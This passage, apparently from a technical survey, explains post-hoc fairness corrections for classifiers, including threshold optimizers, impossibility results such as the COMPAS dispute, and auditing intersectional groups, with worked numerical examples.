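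The 2020 preprint gives these odds as 1/2, which fails parity because it would accept 29% of women and 40% of men. Alabdulmohsin and Lucic give the correct value, 7/10, in their 2021 paper. They add that the best rule still needs a lottery if the constraint tolerates a gap of less than 12/70, or about 17 percentage points, which is the gap when the classifier accepts all the women of type 0.

Real scores can also cluster. One common method, k-nearest neighbours, scores a person by the outcomes of the most similar people in the data. With ten neighbours there are only eleven possible scores, so many people tie. Neural networks often give nearly everyone a score close to 0 or 1.

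### The Randomized Threshold Optimizer

Alabdulmohsin and Lucic turned this theory into an algorithm, the Randomized Threshold Optimizer. In its main version, the $K$ groups are the values of the sensitive attribute, and the acceptance rates of any two groups may differ by at most a tolerance $\alpha$. Each group's rate must lie within $\alpha/2$ of a common target $\rho$. Since a group can miss this range on either side, it gets two multipliers, $\lambda_k$ for a rate that is too high and $\mu_k$ for one that is too low. The algorithm works as follows, with $R(x)$ for the score and $\kappa$ for the width of the ramp:

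1. Set every multiplier to zero.
2. Draw a person at random from data that the original model was not trained on, and look up their group $k$.
3. Calculate their current chance of acceptance, $h(x)=(2R(x)-1-\lambda_k+\mu_k)/\kappa$, replacing negative values with 0 and values above 1 with 1.
4. Change $\lambda_k$ by a small multiple of $h(x)-\rho-\alpha/2$, and $\mu_k$ by the same multiple of $\rho-\alpha/2-h(x)$. If either becomes negative, reset it to zero.
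5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the multipliers settle, then use the formula in step 3 to decide about new people.

The fourth step raises the threshold for a group when its members' chances are above the permitted range and lowers it when they are below. Individual draws are noisy, but over many draws the multipliers respond to the group's average.

The lender has a target of 50% and no tolerance. Group 1 starts with an acceptance rate of 70%, so $\lambda_1$ rises from zero. It stops at about 0.2, when group 1 applicants with a score of 0.6 no longer get loans. $\mu_2$ rises until group 2 applicants with a score of 0.4 get loans. The resulting thresholds are close to 0.6 and 0.4 and give the same decisions as thresholds of 0.7 and 0.3.

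The algorithm does not compute the best target or ramp width, so Alabdulmohsin and Lucic tried several values of each and chose among them using separate validation data.

They also bounded the errors of the corrected classifier. With 95% probability, its error rate exceeds that of the best classifier satisfying the constraint on the correction data by at most

$$2\,\mathbb{E}|\eta-R| \;+\; 2\kappa \;+\; \frac{8(2+1/\kappa)}{N^{1/3}} \;+\; 4\sqrt{\frac{2K+7.4}{N}},$$

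where $N$ is the number of people in the data used for the correction. The first term measures how far the original score is from the Bayes-optimal score, and no amount of correction data reduces it. The second is the cost of using a ramp instead of a sharp threshold. The other two terms come from learning the multipliers from a limited sample.

Only the last term depends on the number of groups, $K$, and it grows roughly with the square root of $K$. With 50,000 people, this term is 0.06 for two groups and 0.19 for fifty. Keeping it constant as $K$ grows requires increasing the amount of data roughly in proportion to $K$.

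The bound is much too loose to predict the error rate on a dataset of this size. With $\kappa=0.1$ and 50,000 people, the third term alone is 2.6, although an error rate cannot exceed 1. Reducing that term below 0.1 would require data on nearly 900 million people. The bound does show that the correction approaches the best possible one as the data grows, if the original score also approaches the Bayes-optimal score and the ramp narrows slowly enough.

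A second bound limits how far the gap between groups can exceed the tolerance on new people. $K$ appears only inside a logarithm, so adding groups barely loosens the bound. However, the printed bound uses the total sample size, while the algorithm learns each group's acceptance rate only from that group's members. The rate for a group with 50 members among 50,000 people cannot be as reliable as the formula implies. Xian and Zhao's corresponding bound is more plausible because it loosens as the smallest group's share of the population shrinks.

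In experiments, the Randomized Threshold Optimizer usually came close to parity with a moderate loss of accuracy. For a k-nearest-neighbours classifier on census data, it reduced the gap between the sexes from 24 percentage points to 2, while an older method without randomization reduced it to 8. For a neural network that classified photographs of celebrities, it reduced the gap from 40 points to 2, compared with 15 for the older method. Alabdulmohsin and Lucic attribute the difference to clustered scores.

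The loss of accuracy depended on the task. A random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) lost 1.3 points on the census data, from 85.7% to 84.4%. The four image classifiers lost between 5 and 8 points.

### One person's decision depends on everyone else's

Without constraints, a lender can decide about an applicant from that applicant's score alone. *Omnipredictors for Constrained Optimization* (Hu, Livni-Navon and colleagues, 2022) points out that this is no longer possible once there is a constraint, even if every score is the true probability. Its simplest example is a budget for treating patients. Whether treating one more patient would exceed the budget depends on how many others are treated, which a rule based only on that patient's score cannot take into account.

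Fairness constraints have the same effect through the multiplier, which depends on the scores of the whole population. In the corrected loan example, an applicant from group 2 with a score of 0.4 gets a loan. If group 1's applicants had the same scores as group 2's, a shared threshold of 0.5 would already accept 30% of each group, the multiplier would be zero, and the same applicant, still scoring 0.4, would be turned down.

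The population of three types shows the effect on a lottery. If ten more type 1 men apply, 30 of 60 men get a yes, or 50%. Parity now requires accepting 35 of the 70 women, so each type 0 woman's chance of a yes rises from 70% to 87.5%.

Hu and colleagues deal with this by treating the scores as if they were true probabilities, using them to simulate the population's outcomes, and solving the constrained problem on that simulated population. This needs no retraining, but it needs the constraints and some description of the population, neither of which is in a single applicant's file.

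It also means an organisation cannot safely adjust a corrected classifier by hand. Xian and Zhao note that changing the threshold after a correction generally breaks fairness, and that a different acceptance rate requires a new correction. If the lender became more cautious and raised both thresholds by 0.15, to 0.85 and 0.45, it would accept nobody from group 1 and 30% of group 2.

### What happened when the list was too short

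The 2020 paper tested how much the choice of groups matters on the Adult dataset, which contains 48,842 US census records. The task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Alabdulmohsin trained a random forest, a k-nearest-neighbours classifier and a neural network, and corrected each in two ways. One correction required parity between the sexes across the whole population, and the other required it within every racial group.

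Enforcing parity overall increased the gap between the sexes among American Indians in all three classifiers. Correcting within each racial group removed the gap, with little further effect on accuracy.

This can happen because overall parity has only one multiplier, which shifts the threshold for women in the same direction in every racial group. Suppose women are accepted less often than men in a large group and equally often in a small one. Lowering the threshold for all women closes the overall gap, but women in the small group are then accepted more often than men in that group. With a separate constraint for each group, the small group's multiplier is zero and its thresholds don't change.

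This is evidence that the wrong list can do harm, but the size of the effect is uncertain. American Indians make up about 1% of the dataset, and the test used a fifth of the records, so the gap in that group was measured on roughly a hundred people. Three classifiers gave the same result, but that is weaker confirmation if all three were tested on the same people.

The paper's error rates also look high. It reports that enforcing overall parity raised the test error from 34.1% to 35.0%. Alabdulmohsin and Lucic later published accuracies for a random forest of the same depth on the same dataset, which correspond to errors of 14.3% before correction and 15.6% after. The 2020 paper doesn't explain why its errors are so high, so its figures are more useful for comparing corrections than for judging how well these classifiers perform.

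### More general corrections

Later methods handle more kinds of constraint, but they all take the constraints as an input. Xian and Zhao's LinearPost algorithm covers statistical parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds, works with more than two possible decisions, and accepts overlapping groups. It adds a "fairness risk" to the expected cost of each possible decision about a person and picks the decision with the lowest sum. The fairness risk is a weighted sum of the person's probabilities of belonging to each group, with weights that come from the multipliers of a linear program. LinearPost breaks ties at random by adding a tiny amount of noise to the scores.

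LinearPost also works when the organisation does not know a person's sensitive attribute when it makes a decision. For statistical parity with yes or no decisions, the person's threshold is an average of the groups' thresholds, weighted by the estimated probability that the person belongs to each group. With group thresholds of 0.7 and 0.3, somebody with a 60% chance of belonging to the first group would have a threshold of 0.54. The organisation still has to name the groups in advance, because it needs a model that estimates who belongs to them.

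There can be many constraints. In one of Xian and Zhao's experiments, a classifier had to identify which of 28 occupations a short biography described. Equalized odds between women and men took 3,136 constraints to write out in full. A rival method that searches a grid of possible multipliers takes time that grows exponentially with the number of constraints, but a linear program remains manageable.

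Yang, Huang and Chang (2025), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features*, give every combination of sensitive attributes its own multiplier, so two sexes and five racial categories produce ten multipliers. Their theory also covers constraints on ratios, such as a rule that no group's acceptance rate may fall below 80% of the overall rate. The best classifier again compares a score with a shifted threshold, and it may need to decide at random for people whose score equals the threshold.

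*Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses one multiplier per constraint for problems with many possible decisions, without assuming that scores are smoothly spread. Zhang, Li and colleagues report a better balance of accuracy and fairness across four datasets than earlier methods, including LinearPost. They derive both a correction and a training method from the same formula. The training method alternates between updating the model and updating the multipliers.

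*Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (2025) maps the true and false positive rates that a given score can achieve in each group, then looks for a fair solution among those rates instead of searching for thresholds directly. The mapping requires knowing the groups. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (2026) estimates how much accuracy must be lost to satisfy a constraint, using only probabilities and no individual records. It also describes each group's best fair threshold as 1/2 plus a shift that depends on the criterion, the data and the tolerance.

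The tolerance is the easiest of these choices to leave until late. Sakata and Fukuchi consider statistical parity between two groups, where a single multiplier controls both thresholds. The difference between the groups' acceptance rates moves in only one direction as the multiplier increases, so a computer can find the right multiplier for a new tolerance by repeatedly halving the range of possible values.

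They also propose training the model so that relaxing the tolerance later recovers more accuracy. During training, the method pulls people's features towards the decision boundary of the classifier with exact parity. It therefore needs the sensitive attribute and the criterion from the start, and only the tolerance can be chosen later.

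## What happens when the fairness criterion is changed or a second one is added?

An organisation that switches to a new fairness criterion has to correct its classifier again, but the switch may reduce accuracy only slightly. Keeping the old criterion and adding the new one can reduce accuracy far more, even if meeting either one alone has little effect.

### Two cheap criteria that are expensive together

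The three-type population from the previous section has 30 women and 30 men of type −1, 40 women of type 0 and 20 men of type 1. The value of $\eta$ is 0 for type −1, 1/2 for type 0 and 1 for type 1. The classifier sees only a person's type, and sex doesn't help predict the outcome among people of the same type. The classifier accepts people of types −1, 0 and 1 with probabilities $f_{-1}$, $f_0$ and $f_1$.

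Statistical parity requires women and men to have equal acceptance rates:

$$\frac{30f_{-1}+40f_0}{70}=\frac{30f_{-1}+20f_1}{50}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad f_0=0.3f_{-1}+0.7f_1 .$$

Rejecting all of type −1 and accepting all of type 1 then gives $f_0=0.7$, as before. The people with positive outcomes are 20 women of type 0 and 20 men of type 1, so equal opportunity requires $f_0=f_1$. Accepting everyone of both types satisfies this.

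If both criteria must hold, then $f_0=f_1$ and the parity equation becomes $f_1=0.3f_{-1}+0.7f_1$, so $f_1=f_{-1}$. Everybody must therefore have the same chance $f$ of being accepted. The expected number of errors is $60f+20+20(1-f)=40+40f$, which is smallest when $f=0$ and the classifier rejects everybody.

| Criterion | $f_{-1}$ | $f_0$ | $f_1$ | Error rate | Gap in acceptance rates | Gap among positives |
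|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | 0 | 7/10 | 1 | 1/6 | 0 | 30 points |
| Equal opportunity | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/6 | 17 points | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |

Switching from parity to equal opportunity accepts 12 more women without changing the expected number of errors. Imposing either criterion alone adds no expected errors here, but imposing both doubles the error rate. Two criteria together can therefore add far more errors than the sum of what each adds alone.

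The classifier could do better if it also knew each person's sex. It could accept everyone of types 0 and 1, plus two in seven of the type −1 men, chosen by lottery. It would then accept 57% of both women and men, and the expected number of errors would be about 29 instead of 40. But the errors added by the lottery would all be acceptances of men whose outcomes are certain to be negative, made only to raise the men's acceptance rate.

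### Groups with different base rates

Other pairs of criteria conflict even if the classifier knows everyone's group. The cause is a difference in base rates, which are the shares of people in each group whose outcomes are positive. Let $p$ be a group's base rate, TPR its true positive rate (the share of positive people accepted) and FPR its false positive rate (the share of negative people accepted). The group's acceptance rate is

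$$p\cdot\mathrm{TPR}+(1-p)\cdot\mathrm{FPR}.$$

Equalized odds makes TPR and FPR the same in both groups. If the base rates differ, the groups' acceptance rates can be equal only if TPR equals FPR. Such a classifier accepts people with negative outcomes just as often as people with positive ones, so it is useless for predicting the outcome.

Chouldechova found a similar conflict between equalized odds and predictive parity. Let PPV, the positive predictive value, be the share of accepted people whose outcomes are positive. In a group with base rate $p$, a share $p\cdot\mathrm{TPR}$ of everyone is accepted and positive, and a share $(1-p)\cdot\mathrm{FPR}$ is accepted and negative. Dividing the second by the first gives $(1-\mathrm{PPV})/\mathrm{PPV}$, so

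$$\mathrm{FPR}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\mathrm{PPV}}{\mathrm{PPV}}\cdot\mathrm{TPR}.$$

If two groups have the same PPV and TPR but different base rates, their false positive rates generally have to differ. In the following example, a lender achieves a TPR and a PPV of 80% in both groups.

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would repay | 50 | 20 |
| Repayers accepted (80%) | 40 | 16 |
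| All accepted (of whom 80% repay) | 50 | 20 |
| Defaulters accepted | 10 of 50 | 4 of 80 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

This conflict was central to a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. Here a "positive" outcome is a new offence, and a "yes" decision labels someone high-risk. Journalists at ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely to be labelled high-risk as white defendants who did not reoffend. Northpointe, the developer, replied that the tool satisfied predictive parity. Both were right about the numbers. Among the 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, whose data Chouldechova analysed, 51% of black and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If PPV and TPR were equal across the two groups, the identity would make the false positive rate 1.6 times as high for black defendants as for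 white defendants. The actual ratio was higher because COMPAS also identified a larger share of reoffenders among black defendants than among white defendants.

Some critics thought ProPublica's cutoff for "high risk" was too low, but Chouldechova found a large imbalance at the higher cutoff they preferred too. She also calculated how such a gap could affect sentences. If a high-risk label adds a year to a sentence, and the false positive rate is 20% in one group and 5% in another, people who would not reoffend serve about eight weeks longer on average in the first group.

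Kim, Chen and Talwalkar (2020), in *FACT*, show that a classifier can satisfy predictive parity and equalized odds together only if the base rates are equal, it has no false positives, or it has no true positives. A classifier can have no false positives without predicting perfectly. For example, a lender who accepts only people certain to repay has a PPV of 100% and an FPR of zero in both groups, even if it turns away many others who would repay. It can then use a lottery to accept the same share of repayers in each group.

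### The conflict for scores

A lender could hope to avoid the problem by publishing scores and leaving the decisions to somebody else. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that scores have a conflict of their own. They considered three conditions:

- The score is calibrated within each group.
- People with positive outcomes have the same average score in both groups.
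- People with negative outcomes have the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. The proof is short. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate $p$. If $y$ is the average score of people with positive outcomes and $x$ that of people with negative outcomes, then

$$(1-p)x+py=p, \qquad\text{so}\qquad x=\frac{p}{1-p}(1-y).$$

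The other two conditions require $x$ and $y$ to be the same in both groups. If $p$ differs between the groups, this is possible only if $y=1$ and $x=0$, which is perfect prediction.

The lender in the first section has a calibrated score and base rates of 62% in group 1 and 38% in group 2. Among people who would repay, the average score is 0.69 in group 1 and 0.49 in group 2. Among people who would default, the average is 0.51 in group 1 and 0.31 in group 2.

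Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that the conditions can be approximately satisfied only if the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. For example, suppose a score is calibrated, two groups have base rates of 50% and 20%, and the groups' average scores may differ by at most 0.05, both among people with positive outcomes and among people with negative outcomes. People with positive outcomes must then have an average score of at least 0.92 in the first group and 0.87 in the second, which few lenders can achieve when predicting repayment.

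The next table lists conditions for classifiers. "Two-sided predictive parity" means that the rate of positive outcomes among accepted people is the same in every group, and so is the rate among rejected people. This is the form calibration takes when the only output is yes or no. The table assumes that accepted people have positive outcomes more often than rejected people.

| Criteria | Possible together only if |
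|---|---|
| Statistical parity and equalized odds | base rates are equal, or TPR equals FPR |
| Predictive parity and equalized odds | base rates are equal, or there are no false positives, or no true positives |
| Two-sided predictive parity and statistical parity | base rates are equal |
| Two-sided predictive parity and equal opportunity | base rates are equal, or no rejected person has a positive outcome |

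The last two rows come from Kim and colleagues, who derived many such conditions by writing the criteria as equations in the counts of correct and incorrect decisions. The last row shows that equal opportunity, which is half of equalized odds, is enough to create a conflict.

### What a correction can equalise

These results limit every classifier, including one trained from the start to be fair. Canetti, Cohen and colleagues (2019), in *From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions*, asked the narrower question of what an organisation can achieve with only a calibrated score and each person's group.

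Sometimes correcting a classifier after training cannot even achieve predictive parity. If the score gives everyone in a group the group's base rate, it is calibrated, but any selection from the group has that base rate as its PPV. If two such groups have different base rates, no correction can equalise their PPVs.

Equal PPV is easier to achieve when the same score values occur in both groups, as they do for the lender. Even then, a single threshold for everyone is guaranteed to equalize PPV only if the lender accepts only applicants with the top score. With separate thresholds and lotteries, the lender can give both groups the same PPV anywhere between the higher of the two base rates (62%) and the top score (80%).

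This lender can satisfy predictive parity with the fewest errors by leaving group 1 at 70 loans and a PPV of 74%, and accepting only the 10 people in group 2 who score 0.8 and 4 of the 20 who score 0.6. This cuts group 2 from 30 loans to 14, whereas statistical parity would raise it to 50. Predictive parity produces 59 errors in total, compared with 64 under statistical parity, so a lender that looked only at errors would prefer predictive parity, even though it takes loans away from the group that already had fewer.

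Canetti and colleagues point out that when one group's scores are consistently higher, equalising PPV holds the lower-scoring group to a stricter standard. They found this pattern in the COMPAS data, where equalising PPV led to a more permissive rule for white defendants. They also proved that thresholds cannot always equalise both PPV and its counterpart for rejected people, even if the base rates are equal.

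Predictive parity can also require a rule that no threshold produces. *Fair Bayes-Optimal Classifiers Under Predictive Parity* (2022) gives conditions under which the most accurate rule that satisfies predictive parity rejects some of the best-qualified people in a group, which it calls within-group unfairness. Suppose a lender has 500 applicants in one group who all score 0.7, while in another group 80 applicants score 0.9 and 20 score 0.6. The first group's PPV is 70% whichever applicants the lender accepts. To bring the second group's PPV down to 70%, the lender must accept twice as many people who score 0.6 as people who score 0.9. The best it can do is accept all 20 people who score 0.6 and 10 who score 0.9, turning away the other 70 who score 0.9. An organisation that switches to predictive parity may therefore need to change more than its thresholds.

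Letting the classifier pass some people on to another decision-maker partly avoids the conflict between criteria. Canetti and colleagues choose these people at random, with probabilities that depend on score and group, so that the scores of those who remain have the same distribution in every group. A single threshold then gives the remaining people in each group the same error rates and predictive values.

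The lender would pass 40 people from group 1 who score 0.8 and 40 from group 2 who score 0.2 to a second decision-maker. Of the 60 people left in each group, a threshold of 0.5 accepts 30, and 20 of those 30 repay. But the people passed on have the clearest scores. If a loan officer sees those scores, accepts the 40 from group 1 and rejects the 40 from group 2, the final decisions are exactly those of the original shared threshold, with 70 loans in group 1 and 30 in group 2. Canetti and colleagues acknowledge that the impossibility results still apply to the whole process. Passing people on makes more sense if the second decision-maker has better information, such as the results of an expensive investigation.

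### Why a switch should restart from the original score

Applying the next correction to an already corrected classifier would cause two problems for the lender.

Suppose a lender has adjusted its decisions to satisfy statistical parity, kept only the yes and no decisions, and now wants equal opportunity. It accepts 65% of repayers in group 1 and 74% in group 2. Without the scores, it cannot distinguish a rejected applicant who scored 0.6 from one who scored 0.2. The option with the fewest errors is to withdraw about 12% of group 2's loans at random. This achieves equal opportunity with about 65 errors, but acceptance rates are now 50% and 44%, so statistical parity no longer holds. Starting again from the original scores would have achieved equal opportunity with about 62 errors.

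The second correction undoes the first because it solves a new optimisation problem without the parity constraint, so it can make any change that reduces errors or helps with equal opportunity, whatever the effect on parity. The second correction also makes more errors than necessary because the first reduced four score values to two decisions.

A lender that wants both criteria has to impose them in one calculation on the original scores. In this example, that produces about 71 errors, compared with 56 before any correction. The lender also has to accept some people in group 2 with low scores in place of others with higher scores, because accepting the 50 with the highest scores would include too many repayers.

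Experiments on real data have mostly tested single corrections, but they show that correcting for one criterion can easily damage another. In *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, Jiang and Dobriban applied Xian and Zhao's method to the COMPAS data. Correcting for statistical parity alone cut the gap in acceptance rates from 28 percentage points to 6, but increased the gap in PPV from 7 to 15. If someone had already corrected the classifier for predictive parity, this step could have undone that correction.

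### Allowing small gaps

The impossibility results are strictest when the criteria must hold exactly. In the population of three types, the classifier can keep both gaps below 11 percentage points without extra errors by accepting 89% of type 0. If each gap may be as large as 5 points, the expected number of errors is about 31, compared with 20 without constraints and 40 with exact equality.

Hsu, Mazumder and colleagues (2022), in *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility*, developed a correction that addresses statistical parity, equalized odds and predictive parity at once, allowing a limited gap between groups on each instead of requiring exact equality. It sorts scores into bins and calculates, for each group, the probability of moving a person from one bin to another. It chooses these probabilities to change scores as little as possible while keeping every gap within its tolerance.

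Predictive parity makes this difficult because moving people into or out of a bin changes both its number of positive outcomes and its total number of people, so the constraint involves a ratio of two unknowns. Hsu and colleagues approximate the resulting products with yes-or-no variables, which turns the problem into a mixed-integer linear program. A standard solver can then find a good solution and calculate how far it might be from the best one.

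In one test, the method roughly halved the violations of statistical parity and equalized odds, and the scores ranked people almost as well as before. The violation of predictive parity stayed at about 0.15. Another correction, designed to keep scores calibrated while balancing a mixture of the two error rates, increased the predictive parity violation to 0.41.

These figures can understate the gap in acceptance rates, because Hsu and colleagues measure the largest gap in any single bin. With ten bins, a gap of 2 points in each of the top five could add up to a gap of 10 points in acceptance rates. On the COMPAS data, Jiang and Dobriban found that the method left a gap of 26 points in acceptance rates, barely below the original 28. They attribute the method's limits partly to fixing each group's threshold at its median score.

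Their own method sets a target PPV, which turns the ratio into a linear constraint, and repeats the calculation for other targets. They required gaps of at most 5 percentage points in acceptance rates, true positive rates, false positive rates and PPV. The table gives average results on COMPAS, with gaps in percentage points.

| | Original classifier | Corrected for four criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 68% | 61% |
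| Gap in acceptance rates | 28 | 5 |
| Gap in true positive rates | 27 | 3 |
| Gap in false positive rates | 19 | 5 |
| Gap in PPV | 7 | 7 |
| Gap in positive outcomes among rejected people | 3 | 15 |

The correction kept the PPV gap from growing but did not reduce it, and it slightly missed the 5-point target. A better algorithm would not have improved accuracy much, since even a correction fitted to the test data reached only 62%. Much of the disparity shifted to the measure in the last row, which was not constrained.

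Jiang and Dobriban then included that row in a test on census income data with five groups, and dropped the constraints on acceptance rates and false positive rates. The remaining constraints are an approximate version of two-sided predictive parity with equal opportunity, the last combination in the table of conditions above. With a tolerance of 5 points, they often found no solution. With a tolerance of 10, accuracy fell from 78% to 57%, and the gap in acceptance rates doubled from 24 points to 48. Small tolerances help, but some combinations still reduce accuracy greatly.

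### Changing what people do

The calculations so far take base rates as given. Penn and Patty (2026) drop this assumption in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*. In their model, people decide whether to comply with a requirement, such as paying a tax, knowing that a classifier will later judge them on imperfect evidence. The positive outcome is compliance, so a group's base rate depends on its members' incentives.

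Complying costs a person $c$, and a favourable decision is worth $r$, which Penn and Patty call the stakes. Compliance raises the chance of a favourable decision from FPR to TPR, so a person complies if

$$c\le r\,(\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}).$$

The organisation first corrects the classifier with lotteries so that both groups have the same TPR and FPR. It then adjusts the stakes for each group until both groups comply at the same rate, which makes their base rates equal. With equal base rates and equal error rates, the PPVs are also equal, so equalized odds and predictive parity both hold.

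Suppose compliance costs follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in each group, averaging 0 in group X and 1 in group Y. (A negative cost means that somebody prefers to comply anyway.) Without incentives, 50% of group X and 16% of group Y comply. If TPR exceeds FPR by 50 percentage points, compliance reaches 69% in both groups when the stakes are 1 for group X and 3 for group Y, which means the same favourable decision must be worth three times as much to somebody in group Y.

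Penn and Patty prove that unequal stakes are unavoidable if one group's costs are higher across the whole distribution. If the two cost distributions cross, equal stakes can work, but the result isn't always desirable. In one of their examples, strong incentives raise compliance to 84% in both groups. In another, the only equal stakes that work penalise compliance, which falls to 16% in both groups.

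The approach works only if an organisation controls the stakes and people can still change their behaviour. Penn and Patty exclude past criminal history and medical diagnoses for this reason. A tax authority could perhaps vary its penalties or rewards, but it would have to justify attaching different consequences to the same decision for different groups.

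## How many groups can be protected, and can more be added later?

An organisation that wants equal rates can protect far more groups than anyone could list by hand, as long as it limits the collection of groups before it computes the correction. If it instead tries to minimise errors within each group, it can add groups one at a time, even after it has started using the classifier.

### Parity by sex and by region, but not within either region

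Suppose an employer receives applications from 100 women and 100 men in the north of a country, and from 100 women and 100 men in the south. The table shows how many of them it hires.

| | Women | Men | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 30 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 40 of 200 |
| South | 10 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 40 of 200 |
| All | 40 of 200 | 40 of 200 | 80 of 400 |

The hiring rate is 20% for women, men, northerners and southerners. But in the north women are three times as likely as men to be hired, and in the south the ratio is reversed. Kearns and colleagues call this pattern fairness gerrymandering, and their example with black men and white women is its most extreme form.

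If the employer corrects only the north, by hiring 20 women and 20 men there, it hires 30 women and 50 men overall, so parity by sex no longer holds. The employer has to consider all the overlapping groups in one calculation, which here leads it to hire 20 people from each combination of sex and region.

Two yes/no attributes give four full combinations, and ten give 1,024. A group can also be defined by only some of the attributes, as "women over 60" is, so each attribute can be yes, no or unspecified. Ten attributes therefore define $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ groups, and every person belongs to 1,024 of them.

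Many real attributes have more than two values. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) uses the example of a hypothetical survey with 6 options for religion, 7 for race, 20 for country of origin and 3 for sexual orientation, which make 2,520 combinations. It argues that it is unclear where to stop intersecting groups, and that a thousand or more constraints could make the solution much worse or leave none. Parity and equal error rates always have a solution, because accepting everybody satisfies them. The loss of accuracy and the question of where to stop are more serious worries.

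### Weighting groups by size

Kearns and colleagues require every group $g$ in a chosen collection to satisfy

$$P(g)\,\bigl|P(\hat Y=1\mid g)-P(\hat Y=1)\bigr|\;\le\;\gamma .$$

A group's weighted gap is its share of the population times the gap between its acceptance rate and the overall rate. If women in the north are a quarter of the applicants and their hiring rate is 10 points above average, their weighted gap is 0.025. The weighted gap is also the size of the covariance between belonging to the group and being accepted. Theorem 2 uses a covariance too, but it compares women with men inside a group, while the weighted gap compares the group with the whole population.

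The weighting gives small groups little protection. With $\gamma=0.01$, a group's acceptance rate can differ from the average by up to 4 percentage points if the group makes up a quarter of the population, and by up to 10 if it makes up a tenth. A group with 1% of the population, such as the American Indians in the Adult dataset, passes however the classifier treats it. If ten yes/no attributes divide a population evenly, each of the 1,024 combinations of all ten contains about 0.1% of it, so every one of these groups passes too. Only groups defined by six or fewer attributes are large enough to fail.

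Kearns and colleagues include the weighting because a sample contains little information about tiny groups. But checking many groups at once needs little extra data. Suppose we want to estimate, for each group, the share of the population that both belongs to it and gets accepted. By a standard calculation, about 53,000 records are enough to estimate this share to within one percentage point for all 1,024 full combinations at once, with 95% confidence. For all 59,049 groups, about 73,000 records are enough.

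Some useful collections are infinite, such as all groups of the form "everyone older than $t$". Their complexity is measured by the VC dimension, which is the largest number of people that the collection can divide in every possible way. The age groups have a VC dimension of 1. They can include or exclude any one person, but they cannot include a 30-year-old and exclude a 50-year-old. Kearns and colleagues prove that with $m$ records, the error in the estimated weighted gaps is at most about

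$$\sqrt{\frac{(d_{\mathcal H}+d_{\mathcal G})\log m}{m}},$$

where $d_{\mathcal G}$ is the VC dimension of the groups and $d_{\mathcal H}$ that of the classifiers under consideration. The number of groups does not appear. With continuous features, the collection of all possible groups has an infinite VC dimension, and no amount of data is enough. It always includes the group made up of exactly those people in the sample whom the classifier accepted.

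These bounds apply to the weighted gap. The unweighted gap in a small group is much harder to estimate. If 50,000 people fall evenly into 1,024 groups, each group has about 49 members, and an acceptance rate of 20% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. As groups get smaller, the uncertainty eventually exceeds the disparity itself, which *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) calls a resolution limit. Its training method penalises only disparities too large for chance to explain. This avoids correcting random differences, but it also does nothing about a real disparity in a small group until there is enough data to confirm it. The paper's tests included at most a few hundred groups.

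### Finding the group with the largest gap

A computer can check 59,049 groups one by one, but forty yes/no attributes would give about 12 billion billion groups. With that many, an auditor has to search for an unfair group without checking every one.

Kearns and colleagues show that this search is a prediction problem. Suppose a classifier accepts half of all applicants. Somebody who knows only whether each applicant belongs to group $g$ tries to guess the decisions, guessing yes for members and no for everyone else. These guesses are correct with probability

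$$\tfrac12+2\,P(g)\bigl(P(\hat Y=1\mid g)-\tfrac12\bigr).$$

For example, if the employer above hired 70, 30, 30 and 70 people from the four cells, women in the north would have a weighted gap of $0.25\times0.2=0.05$. A guess that the employer hired every woman in the north and nobody else would be right for 70 of those women and 170 of the other applicants, or 60% of all 400. If a group's acceptance rate is below average, the opposite guess is right more than half the time. An auditor can therefore find a group with a large weighted gap by finding a rule that predicts the decisions better than a coin toss.

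Learning theorists call this task weak agnostic learning. It is weak because the rule needs to beat chance only slightly, and agnostic because there may be no rule in the collection that fits the decisions well. Auditing a collection of groups is equivalent to this task, so a fast method for one would give a fast method for the other. Under standard assumptions, no method is fast in every case, even for simple collections such as combinations of yes/no attributes.

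The difficulty remains even when the groups are large and simple. Huang and Juba (2026), in *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals*, consider people described by $d$ independent features that each follow a bell curve. Each group is the half of the population on one side of a flat boundary through the centre. Assuming that Learning With Errors, a well-known problem from cryptography, is hard enough, they prove that no algorithm whose running time is polynomial in $d$ can always find a group whose weighted gap is close to the largest, or even at least a fixed polynomial fraction of the largest, such as $1/d^2$.

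These are worst-case results. Regression and other standard learning methods often work well on real data, and any method that can predict a classifier's decisions from people's attributes can also audit it. But although anyone can verify that a group is treated unfairly once an auditor has found it, a failed search does not prove that no such group exists.

Kearns and colleagues build the search into training as a game between two algorithms, a learner and an auditor:

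1. The learner finds the classifier with the lowest total of errors and fairness penalties. At first there are no penalties.
2. The auditor searches for the group with the largest weighted gap.
3. If the gap exceeds $\gamma$, the auditor adds a penalty for that group.
4. They repeat these steps, each responding to the average of the other's past choices. The final rule picks one of the learner's classifiers at random for each decision.

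The penalties work like the multipliers in a post-hoc correction, but only the groups the auditor finds need one. Another version of the game, in which the learner adds random noise, provably gets close to the best solution in a polynomial number of steps if the learner and the auditor can both solve their prediction problems exactly.

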